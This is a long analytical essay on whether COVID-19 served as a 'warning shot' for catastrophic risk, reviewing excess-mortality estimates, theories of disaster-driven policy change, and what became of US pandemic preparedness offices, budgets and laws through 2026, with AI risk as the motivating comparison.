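# Did COVID-19 act as a warning shot? Preparedness after the pandemic and what it implies for AI

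## What is a warning shot, and how can COVID-19 test the idea?

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that first appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it a pandemic in March 2020. Over the next four years it killed millions of people, led to school and border closures, and cost the world trillions of dollars in lost output. Governments responded with new offices, programmes and budgets for preparedness, which means paying in advance for standing capacity to detect, contain and treat outbreaks. Some later cut or closed what they had set up.

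The pandemic bears on the hope that a bad catastrophe will frighten societies into guarding against a worse one. Writers on catastrophic risk call the lesser catastrophe a warning shot, meaning a harmful event that alerts people to a larger danger in time to act.

Some other definitions would settle in advance whether COVID-19 was a warning shot. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, define a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) by increasing concern about future catastrophes. A catastrophe that raised concern without reducing existential risk would not qualify. The same contributors use "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, whether or not it is a catastrophe. The opening post of *What are the most plausible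 AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, sets a stricter bar, under which the event must change the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics. One commenter replied that COVID-19 would probably fail that bar for existential risk from pandemics.

A contributor to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects that the term is "viciously circular" in practice. People promise to take a risk seriously once a warning shot arrives, but then count only the events that convince them as warning shots. The objection is fair, but a definition can avoid the circularity by requiring only that people notice the larger danger, whatever they do next.

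People who hope a disaster will act as a warning shot usually assume that disasters attract attention, that they cause reform, and that the reform lasts. We can check the first claim within weeks using newspapers and opinion polls, but checking whether reform lasts takes years and at least one change of government. The post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) draws part of this distinction, since it treats a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action. It cites COVID-19 as tremendous harm without an adequate preventive response, and lists measures that societies could have bought and mostly have not, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, wastewater monitoring and cleaner indoor air. Kidd (2022), in *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"*, had already asked whether governments' responses to COVID-19 predict their responses to a warning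 about AI, which is why the pandemic's record interests people outside public health.

### The toll

Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths to WHO for 2020 to 2023. Researchers consider this far too low, because many countries tested little and certified causes of death in different ways. Epidemiologists therefore prefer excess mortality, the difference between the number of deaths during a crisis and the number expected in normal times. It includes people who died of the virus without being tested and people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. Excess mortality can also be negative. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, from the Global Burden of Disease project, lists seven countries and territories, including Japan and New Zealand, where fewer people died in 2020 and 2021 than past trends implied.

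The best-known estimate comes from WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), which gives a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million for 2020 and 2021. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) explains the method and slightly revises the total to 14.83 million, which is 2.74 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported for those years.

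Much of that total comes from a model. Only 100 countries had monthly national death counts, and in WHO's African region only 6 of 47 did. For most of the rest, Msemburi and colleagues predicted the missing counts with a regression fitted to the countries with data. Its predictors included the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that came back positive and the strictness of lockdowns. For India, they scaled up from 17 of its 36 states and territories and estimated 4.74 million excess deaths (interval 3.31 to 6.45 million), about a third of the world total.

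Other estimates of excess deaths are similar or higher. The Global Burden of Disease estimates for 2020 and 2021 add up to about 15.9 million. Published figures for those years range from 14.8 to 19.8 million, according to *Impact of COVID-19 on mortality in coastal Kenya*, and uncertainty about Africa accounts for much of the spread. The newest official figure, from WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), is 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, with a peak of 10.4 million in 2021 and still 3.3 million in 2023.

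*Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates*, by Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, reports that life expectancy fell from 76.3 to 74.7 years for women and from 71.4 to 69.3 for men between 2019 and 2021, and that both were back at about the 2019 level by 2023. WHO's figures leave overall life expectancy slightly below its 2019 level. Either way, the pandemic's most visible demographic effect had nearly disappeared within two years of the peak.

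*Avoiding Trillion-Dollar Delays* (Agarwal, 2025) estimates that COVID-19 cost $13.8 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2024, nearly two-thirds of it in low- and middle-income countries. Agarwal measures the loss as the gap between the output the International Monetary Fund forecast in autumn 2019, before anyone knew of the virus, and what it estimated in autumn 2021. Using the 2021 figures excludes the effects of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but it means the numbers for 2022 to 2024 are forecasts. The total leaves out the value of the lives lost and the future earnings children will lose because they missed school.

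### Why COVID-19 can count as a warning

COVID-19 could be a warning shot only if worse pandemics are possible, and the historical record suggests they are. By WHO's figure of 22.1 million deaths, COVID-19 killed a little under 0.3% of the world's population. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, cite estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 2%, roughly seven times that share, and that the Black Death killed 30% of Europe. Other viruses are also deadlier to the people they infect. *Fundamentals of genomic epidemiology* ranks the virus behind COVID-19 below H5N1 influenza and Nipah virus, and notes that the major form of smallpox killed 30% of patients. H5N1 and Nipah do not currently spread easily between people, but a virus that combined their lethality with the spread of COVID-19 would cause a far worse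 pandemic.

How often to expect another is a matter of real disagreement. Glennerster and colleagues build on a catalogue of 476 epidemics since 1600. They take the shape of the distribution (how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones) from the whole period, and the frequency from the most recent 20 years in the data, seven of which had a detectable epidemic. The yearly chance of an epidemic of at least intensity *i*, measured in deaths per thousand people per year, is then

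P(at least *i*) = 7/20 × (1 − Φ₀(*i*)),

where Φ₀(*i*) is the historical probability that an epidemic falls below *i*. For an event at least as severe as COVID-19 this comes to about 1% a year.

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, estimate 2 to 3% a year. Because historical data are sparse and under-reported, they simulate outbreaks from the point where a virus jumps from animals to people, with air travel and weak governance helping it spread. The gap between the two results matters less than it seems when deciding whether to prepare, because over 25 years a 1% annual chance compounds to 22% and a 3% annual chance to slightly more than half.

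Neither calculation models deliberate release, and Madhav and colleagues also exclude laboratory accidents, which is one reason they call their figure a lower bound. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, puts the yearly chance of a pandemic from risky pathogen research, through accident or misuse, at between 0.016% and 0.8%, a range so wide that it mostly reflects ignorance. For the most extreme pandemics there are only expert guesses, and *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* collects some of them. At a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk, participants gave a median 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100, and 10% for an engineered one. The participants were not a random sample, but their estimates would have to be far too high for the danger to be negligible.

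COVID-19 was smaller than the worst that could happen. It may not have alerted people to the larger danger, because they could notice COVID-19 without recognizing that something worse was possible. Somebody who believes that such pandemics come once a century could reasonably conclude from this one that the next is generations away.

COVID-19 was also not the first warning. *Global health 2050*, a 2024 report by a Lancet commission, counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19. In the SARS outbreak of 2003, one guest in a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others. Six of them then boarded international flights, and within days there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. Summers's *Using the lessons of economics to stop global pandemics before they start*, which predates COVID-19, estimates that SARS cost $30 billion in four months.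 It also reports that the 2009 influenza cut tourism to Mexico by 43%, and that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which began in 2014, killed 11,000 people and more than halved Liberia's economic growth.

These episodes left some capacity behind, at least on paper. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which ranks 195 countries by their preparedness for outbreaks, put the United States first. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that the country had about 932,000 excess deaths by the end of 2021, the fourth-highest number in the world. Plans and laboratories are worth having, but counting them is a poor way to predict how well a country will handle a pandemic.

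### The five-stage test

A verdict on COVID-19 as a warning shot therefore needs several measurements. Five stages cover the ground:

1. **Attention.** Did the public and officials come to see the larger danger, beyond the event in front of them?
2. **Adoption.** Did governments pass laws, create bodies or sign agreements because of it?
3. **Funding.** Did regular money follow once the emergency money ran out?
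4. **Survival.** Did the reform outlive a change of government, preferably to a party that had no hand in making it?
5. **Performance.** When the next event came, did the reform make the response faster or better?

An event only has to draw attention to count as a warning shot. It can still fail to improve preparedness at any later stage. An office can exist in law with no staff, or have staff and money and still respond badly. Theories of policy change try to explain what gets a reform through the stages between attention and response.

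The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shows how the test works. It harmed nobody, so it was strictly a warning sign rather than a warning shot, but the same stages apply. The essay *Warning shots* recounts that Americans had known vaguely of Soviet advances in bombs and missiles, but none of it had registered deeply. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on October 4, 1957. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, the US Navy's chief of naval research, called it "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but the public reacted with awe and feared that the next satellite might carry nuclear warheads, so Sputnik clearly passed the attention stage.

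Adoption came within a year, when Congress created the space agency NASA. Its funding reached about 4% of federal spending in the mid-1960s. NASA survived the change from Eisenhower to Kennedy in 1961 and every change of president since. Performance is harder to score because the result can depend on which event counts as the "next event". The United States lost the race to put a person in orbit to Yuri Gagarin in April 1961, but won the race to the Moon in 1969. The same problem will arise with COVID-19, since the outbreaks that have followed it so far are all much smaller.

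### What to compare with what

Nobody can observe a world without COVID-19, so it is hard to tell which later changes the pandemic caused. Some of what governments built after 2020 would have come anyway. Scientists had already spent decades working on mRNA vaccines, for example, which carry genetic instructions that manufacturers can quickly change to target a new virus. Governments that wanted to shrink all public spending might also have made some of the later cuts without the pandemic. But the pandemic may have caused some cuts itself by turning part of the public against health agencies. If so, a full account of its effects has to subtract those cuts from what it led governments to build.

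Estimates of excess deaths show how easily a comparison with an imagined world without the pandemic can go wrong. They rest on far better data than comparisons of health policy do, because many countries have counted deaths for generations. Yet Msemburi and colleagues first put Germany's excess at 195,000. The adjusted death counts for earlier years had a false dip in 2019, which the model treated as a trend, so its estimate of expected deaths was too low. With unadjusted data and a straight trend line, the figure fell to 122,000. If an error in one year's baseline can change the result by more than a third in a country with excellent records, claims about what health policy would have been without COVID-19 should be cautious. Evidence can usually only narrow the range of plausible answers, for instance by showing whether a programme was already under way in 2019, or whether countries that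 COVID-19 hit harder went on to build more.

The other difficulty is that money for health emergencies arrives in surges. Madhav and colleagues describe an entrenched pattern of "panic and neglect", in which a crisis brings a burst of attention and investment that fades once the crisis has passed. Headlines then report cuts, but funding can still be higher than it was before the crisis. Suppose an agency's budget, adjusted for inflation, was 100 in 2019, 400 in 2021 and 150 in 2026. It would have fallen by more than 60% in five years but would still be 50% higher than before the pandemic. NASA's budget followed this pattern. It fell by well over half in real terms in the decade after its peak, but remained far above anything the United States had spent on space before Sputnik.

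The right baseline is therefore 2019, the last year before the pandemic, because the hope about warning shots is that a disaster leaves people better protected than they were before it. The 2021 peak is a useful second comparison because it shows how much of the surge in spending did not last, but much of that spending went to tests, vaccinations and hospital care that nobody meant to keep up in normal times.

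2019 is an imperfect baseline because capacity that year already included whatever SARS and Ebola had prompted, and some of it was already in decline. The danger may also have grown since then. Madhav and colleagues cite evidence that viruses are jumping from animals to people increasingly often, so capacity that has only held steady since 2019 may protect less than it did. Even a country that comfortably exceeds its 2019 level may not have enough capacity, as it could still fall far short of a programme on the scale that Glennerster and colleagues describe. They calculate that about $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year would buy the capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new virus appearing, compared with expected losses from future pandemics of over $700 billion a year.

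## Why would a disaster bring lasting reform, and why might it not?

Governments knew before COVID-19 that preparing for pandemics looked much cheaper than suffering them. *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, cites one estimate that pandemics cost the world $60 billion in an average year, and another that $4.5 billion a year would prepare it for the next health crisis. Most countries still prepared little. Political scientists partly blame a shortage of attention. Ministers and legislators can work on only a few problems at once, and a disaster can make a neglected one a priority. Scholars disagree about what lasts once policymakers turn to other problems.

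### How a disaster can open the way

John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his account, which divides policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the problems competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains the proposals that experts and advocates have ready. The politics stream consists of who holds power, what interest groups want and what politicians think the public mood is. When the streams come together, a policy window opens and advocates can get a reform adopted.

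A disaster mainly affects the problem stream. Statistics can show that a problem is growing, but Kingdon thought that problems usually need "a little push" before people in government notice, and a crisis provides it. Reform still requires a bill and enough votes to pass it. What passes therefore depends heavily on which proposals were ready beforehand, and advocates who start drafting when the disaster strikes may finish after the opportunity has passed.

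Kingdon defined focusing events only loosely. Birkland gave the term a stricter definition in *After Disaster* (1997) in order to study earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By Birkland's definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

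A sudden disaster weakens the people who run existing policy. They can normally explain away a failure, but a sudden event leaves them little time to do so, as Mowl notes in a summary of the book. The added attention also leads to harsher judgments of current policy and brings advocacy groups new members. The effect depends on whether anyone is ready to use the event to press for reform. Birkland compared what witnesses told Congress at hearings on hurricanes and earthquakes. Hurricane witnesses talked mostly about relief, whether or not the hearing concerned a particular storm. Earthquake witnesses also concentrated on relief when the hearing followed a particular quake, but otherwise they discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Pandemics resemble earthquakes in this respect, since epidemiologists and vaccine researchers had spent years making proposals.

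DeLeo and colleagues distinguish two ways officials can learn from a disaster. In instrumental learning they improve the tools they use, and in social learning they change their view of what caused the problem. A new law is not evidence of either, because many laws passed after disasters simply put more money into existing programmes. Some go further. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. School shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, because rival groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem.

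Governments can also learn lessons from one disaster that leave them less ready for a different kind. The United States remade much of its emergency management after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Birkland (2009) therefore asks whether officials learned the "correct" lessons. *Lessons of Disaster* (Birkland, 2006) describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) became a small part of the new Department of Homeland Security, where terrorism took priority over its work on floods and earthquakes. Those reforms met the five-stage test's standard for adoption but not its standard for performance.

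DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 clearly matched Birkland's definition only on harm. The virus reached the United States weeks after China reported it, it spread worldwide, and officials knew of the danger before most of the public did. It dominated politics anyway. The team counted mentions of several diseases in the *Congressional Record* for each quarter from 1995 to 2020 and regressed the counts on worldwide case numbers. By their reading, a rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, went with 70% more mentions. The coefficient of 0.706 is on a logarithmic scale, as is usual in such models, so it implies a doubling. The figure for SARS was 16%.

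Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, ranging from an $8.3 billion health response to the $2 trillion CARES Act. DeLeo and colleagues judge that none sought to prevent a similar crisis, and they liken the laws to disaster relief. Lawmakers were paying for tests, wages and hospital care in the middle of an emergency. A long crisis may create several opportunities for reform, but politicians also have urgent needs to meet with each one. Slower threats can leave more room for preparedness. When H5N1 bird flu spread gradually in the 2000s without causing a pandemic, American policymakers had time to revise how health emergencies were managed and the liability rules for vaccines.

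Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993, second edition 2010), holds that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly. A burst of attention often creates institutions that last for decades and determine who takes part in later decisions. This is the best theoretical support for the hope that a warning shot will bring lasting reform, because the public only has to stay frightened long enough for the government to create an agency, which then continues after the fear fades.

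Baumgartner and Jones add that a later wave of attention can destroy the institutions that an earlier one created. A preparedness agency may therefore be at greater risk when it is back in the news than when the public has forgotten about it.

### How attention drains away

Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to most domestic problems follows a cycle that has little to do with whether those problems are getting better. His main example was Americans' sudden enthusiasm for the environment.

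The cycle starts with a pre-problem stage, when conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed but the public has not noticed. A dramatic event may then bring on what Downs calls "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People are frightened but confident that society can solve the problem quickly without changing much. In the third stage, they learn that a solution would require both money and sacrifice, because the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Downs's example is the car, which causes smog and traffic jams but also takes people where they want to go.

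Interest declines in the fourth stage. Some people become discouraged, others find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and others get bored. By then, people are usually discovering a different issue, which attracts attention because it is newer. In the last stage, the problem enters what Downs calls a "twilight realm", where interest occasionally revives.

Downs still expected some gains to last. Institutions founded during the enthusiasm "almost always persist", he wrote, so a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention and effort than one the public never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Johnson's administration had set up to fight poverty. It was a poor example, because Congress replaced the office with a successor agency in 1975, and that agency closed in 1981. But Head Start, a preschool programme that the office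 had launched, outlived both. Looking only at whether an office still exists can therefore understate the lasting effects of a burst of public attention.

A later test supports Downs on timing. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with changes in the organisation of the federal government and found that organisational activity peaked when concern was highest or just after. If new government bodies appear mainly in that period, people who want one have perhaps a year or two to get it.

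Downs also gave three conditions for a problem to go through the cycle: only a minority suffers badly from it, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. COVID-19 did not meet the first condition in 2020, when it disrupted nearly everyone's life. It came closer once vaccines were available and most of the remaining deaths were among old and ill people. The next pandemic fits that condition better still because it has no victims yet.

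The 2017 working group describes much the same pattern in budgets, a cycle of panic and neglect that Madhav and colleagues also observed. Jim Kim, then president of the World Bank, had called it "panic, neglect, panic, neglect" in 2015, and the phrase remained in use. The working group thought better preparedness might cost less than $1 per person per year in countries with a reasonably good health system, so poverty alone does not explain the neglect.

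Part of the group's explanation is that when preparedness works, nothing happens, so it is hard to defend when it competes for money with clinics and hospitals that patients use every day. Laboratories, animal health, border control and emergency planning also fall under different ministries and budgets, so no single minister loses much when one part deteriorates. Foreign aid may make things worse, because some governments respond to it by moving their own money out of health.

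Some reforms made in a panic last. SARS sped up a revision of the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report outbreaks. The 2005 version required every WHO member to build basic capacity for surveillance and response. But it had no means of enforcement, and in 2014 only a third of countries reported that they could detect, assess and respond to health emergencies. Ebola then prompted WHO to create a health emergencies programme, and governments and foundations to launch the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Preparedness seems to lose much of what it gains after each outbreak, but not all of it. Rules and organisations are easier to keep than the money to run them.

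### What voters reward

Governments might neglect preparedness simply because voters want them to. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data on American counties outside Alaska at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The data covered federal spending in each county on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. They also covered damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while damage averaged $16.5 billion a year.

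Their main regression has the form

Vote = county effect + year effect + β₁ Damage + β₂ Relief + β₃ Preparedness + β₄ Previous vote + error,

where Vote is the share won in a county by the party holding the presidency. They measure damage and spending per person over the three years before the election, in logarithms. The county effect removes anything permanent about a place, such as its usual politics or its exposure to hurricanes, and the year effect removes national swings. What remains is a comparison of the same county at different elections, when it had received more or less money than usual.

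Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they were begun and finished within one presidential term, which counts against the explanation that they withheld credit because a different president had often started the work. They did not reward especially large projects either. Relief had a similar effect on votes over one year and over three, so voters were not responding mainly to the election year. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic in the narrower sense that they will not pay for protection before a disaster happens. But relief won votes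 only when it went directly to individuals, and only 0.4% of preparedness money did, since projects such as levees protect whole towns. The data therefore cannot show whether voters dislike preparedness or just undervalue public goods.

The paper's most quoted number is that $1 of preparedness spending saves about $15 of later damage. Healy and Malhotra first estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 in that cycle. The protection continues in later cycles, but they assume it weakens by 6% a year and discount future savings by 4% a year. Including the savings from all later cycles brings the total to about $15 per dollar.

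That figure is very uncertain. The standard error on the 0.105 is 0.042, which by itself puts the 95% range at roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and the best of the unfunded ones might do less well, as Healy and Malhotra point out. Birkland cites a 2005 study by the Multihazard Mitigation Council that found $4 of benefits per dollar. Either number would justify more spending on floods and storms, but neither is direct evidence about pandemics.

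Healy and Malhotra also found that when a county suffered more damage, relief spending went up but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. They suggest that only very prominent disasters work as warnings, and perhaps not for long. The year after Katrina, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control. Most voters in Los Angeles County supported the bonds, although the county would gain little from them. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked flood protection as their top concern. The questions were not quite the same, so those numbers probably exaggerate the drop.

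Some evidence suggests that voters are less hopeless than this. In the late 1990s FEMA ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better between 1996 and 2000 in the counties that took part than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as no more than suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. It is at least consistent with the idea that people reward preparedness when they can see it. The Bush administration ended the programme in 2001 all the same, and Birkland thinks this was easy partly because FEMA's director had created it without a mandate from Congress. (What helps a reform survive is a subject of its own, which a later section takes up.)

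Hurricane Katrina doesn't fit well with the finding that voters reward relief spending. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that coverage of the botched early response mattered more to voters than the relief money that followed. If so, competence during a disaster can affect votes, which gives politicians some reason to prepare.

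Survey research has since challenged the idea that voters are simply short-sighted. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports on a study in *Political Behavior* that examined how personal exposure to disasters and knowledge of policy affect support for long-term preparedness. The study found that opposition came from missing or mistaken information about the advantages of preparedness over relief, not from a lack of experience with disasters. This suggests that voters can be persuaded, but it also weakens the theory of warning shots. If living through a disaster does not make people want preparedness, someone has to explain the connection while they are still paying attention. People may also support preparedness in a survey without voting for it, so the study qualifies Healy and Malhotra's account but does not overturn it.

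### A four-year term and a 2% risk

An example with invented numbers shows how a politician can reasonably neglect a good investment. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of striking in any year, in line with the pandemic estimates in the previous section, and would do $500 billion of damage. The government can spend $30 billion over two years on protection that then lasts for 30 years and halves the damage. The expected saving is

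0.02 × $250 billion = $5 billion a year,

or $150 billion over the 30 years. Discounting at 4% a year reduces this to about $80 billion, still well over twice the cost.

A president with a four-year term pays the whole $30 billion but gets only two years of protection, worth $10 billion in expected savings. Over that term the project loses $20 billion, and it would need eight years to break even. The chance that the disaster strikes during the two protected years is about 4% (1 − 0.98²), so 96% of the time the president faces the voters after spending $30 billion on something that nobody has seen work. A president who builds nothing has a 92% chance (0.98⁴) of getting through the term without the disaster. In the other 8% of cases, the president can hand out relief, which voters do reward.

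Politicians' short horizons discourage this investment because the costs come before the benefits. If a government could buy the same protection one year at a time, for $3 billion a year, the expected benefits would exceed the costs every year, however short the term. But Healy and Malhotra found no electoral reward even for projects that presidents completed within a single term, so spreading out the payments or giving politicians longer terms would probably not be enough.

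### What the theories predict for COVID-19

None of these theories makes a precise forecast, and most could be made to fit almost any outcome, but they lean in different directions. DeLeo and colleagues, writing during the pandemic, thought Congress would probably reform public health once it receded, and that the changes could be comparable to those after September 11. Downs would expect new institutions to survive on modest budgets, while the working group's account implies that they would lose their funding and, with it, their capacity to do the work.

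Downs, the working group, and Healy and Malhotra all describe people losing interest, but none of them explains why anyone would campaign against preparedness. A later section considers whether organised opposition to health agencies explains the cuts. If it does, Baumgartner and Jones come closest to explaining them, since they allow that attention can be destructive.

| Theory | What it predicts after COVID-19 | What would count against it |
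|---|---|---|
| Kingdon's policy window | Major reforms pass while the pandemic dominates politics, and mostly use proposals that existed before 2020 | Major reforms pass years later, with no new outbreak or change of government to reopen the window |
| Birkland on focusing events | Officials investigate what failed and change how they prevent and detect outbreaks | New laws only add money to existing programmes |
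| Baumgartner and Jones | New bodies last for decades unless a fresh wave of attention brings them down suddenly | New bodies wither slowly while few people are paying attention |
| Downs | Public interest fades within a few years, but most new institutions persist and effort stays above its 2019 level | Most new institutions close, or interest stays high without another outbreak |
| Panic and neglect | Regular funding falls back towards its 2019 level and surges again in the next outbreak | Regular funding stays well above its 2019 level through several quiet years |
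| Healy and Malhotra | Politicians gain votes from relief payments, and neither gain by funding preparedness nor lose by cutting it | Voters reward leaders who keep up preparedness or punish those who cut it |

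## What became of the preparedness offices and budgets the United States set up?

Most of the theories in the previous section predict that funding will decline after a crisis, but they differ on whether new institutions will last. The United States is a good test because its health budgets are public and the presidency changed parties in both 2021 and 2025. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2019 ended three months before the first cases in Wuhan.

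### What the White House requested and what Congress passed

In September 2021 the Biden administration published the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan, which aimed mainly to develop, test and produce vaccines much faster. Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal* describes a programme modelled on Apollo, with a "mission control" centre to coordinate the agencies involved. The administration hoped to get the first $15 billion from a budget bill then before Congress and the other $50 billion over the following decade. In 2022 it raised the request to about $88 billion over five years. This would be mandatory funding, which Congress approves once rather than every year.

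Congress provided neither sum. The budget bill shrank during months of negotiation, and the version that became law in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, contained no pandemic fund. The administration tried again in its fiscal 2025 budget, which included a request for $6.1 billion in mandatory funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to Trust for America's Health (2024), a group that advocates for more public health spending. Congress instead held most health spending at the previous year's level.

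Much of the need the plan identified remains. In July 2026 the College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026) described an official estimate that medical countermeasures would require another $66.9 billion through fiscal 2031. That estimate covers different work from the 2021 plan, so its closeness to the plan's original $65.3 billion is a coincidence.

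Congress did pass more modest measures. In December 2022 it attached the PREVENT Pandemics Act to the annual spending law, which created a White House pandemic office. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) explains that the Act also gave a legal basis to programmes that agencies had started with emergency money, including outbreak forecasting at the CDC. The Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) shows that regular funding for the CDC's core programmes barely moved for a decade, grew by 9.0% in fiscal 2022 and 11.2% in fiscal 2023, and then stopped growing. All of this happened within three years of the outbreak, as the research on Downs's attention cycle would predict.

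### The White House offices

Responding to an outbreak involves the departments responsible for health, agriculture, defence and foreign affairs, none of which can give orders to the others. Presidents have therefore kept some biosecurity staff in the White House, though not consistently. The first Trump administration dissolved the National Security Council (NSC) directorate for global health security in 2018. Biden re-established it on his first day in office, according to the White House (2021).

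The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), which Congress created, opened in 2023. HSToday reports that it took over the work of the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams, and that its first head was Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired major general. It was always small. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts its peak at 15 staff in 2024, while Time counted 18 in January 2025. When bird flu spread among American cattle, the office held regular meetings where agencies shared their plans.

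Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness* reported that more than half of OPPR's staff were due to leave by the inauguration in January 2025, and that in March the new administration had still not replaced them. The administration did choose a respected head, Gerald Parker, a former commander of the Army's infectious disease research institute. He resigned that summer, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say*, and the office was then empty for about a year. In July 2026, during a very large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration chose Sara Brenner, a health department official, to run OPPR. It also brought Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist, back to the NSC as director of bioresponse.

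The White House told NOTUS that the NSC and two other councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. Other offices can coordinate this work, so the empty desks do not prove that nobody was doing it. But some evidence suggests that work stalled. A 2025 executive order required new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. The rules had not appeared more than a year later, and one former official blamed constant turnover among the staff responsible. Former officials praised both appointees, though one complained that nobody could run OPPR as "an army of one". These critics had mostly worked in the same system and may overrate its importance, but one person probably could not do the work that 15 had done.

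The statute that requires OPPR to exist can't guarantee that it is staffed, because the president decides whom to hire. The statute may still have helped in 2026, because the administration could revive the office with a single appointment when it wanted help with several outbreaks at once.

### A preparedness law without a renewal

The older law underlying American preparedness is the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) of 2006. It created the federal agency that pays for late-stage development of medical countermeasures, and it authorises grants to states and hospitals. Congress renewed it in 2013, after the H1N1 influenza pandemic, and in 2019, after Ebola and Zika, each time making changes prompted by the recent outbreaks. Many of the 2019 provisions expired in September 2023, four months after the federal COVID-19 emergency ended, and Congress has not fully renewed the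 law since.

The renewal failed for reasons that had little to do with pandemics. Hardly anyone in Congress opposed renewal itself, but the Senate committee wanted a broad bill that also dealt with drug shortages, while the leaders of the House committee wanted a narrow one. Axios (2024) reported that this disagreement and a series of government funding deadlines had stalled the bill. Negotiators put a compromise into a stopgap spending bill in December 2024. *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026) recounts that they then removed it, along with many other provisions, because President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the size and scope of the whole package.

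The lapse did less damage than it might seem, because most of the expired provisions authorised spending on programmes, and Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorisation runs out, as it has with the state and hospital grants. A few provisions granted powers, such as the power to reassign some state and local health workers temporarily in an emergency. Congress has extended most of these several times, and *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) gives December 2026 as the latest expiry date. But a body can stop meeting even when its authorisation is extended. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Responds to RFI on PAHPA Reauthorization* notes that a presidential advisory council on resistant bacteria, which the 2019 law authorised, has not met since early 2025.

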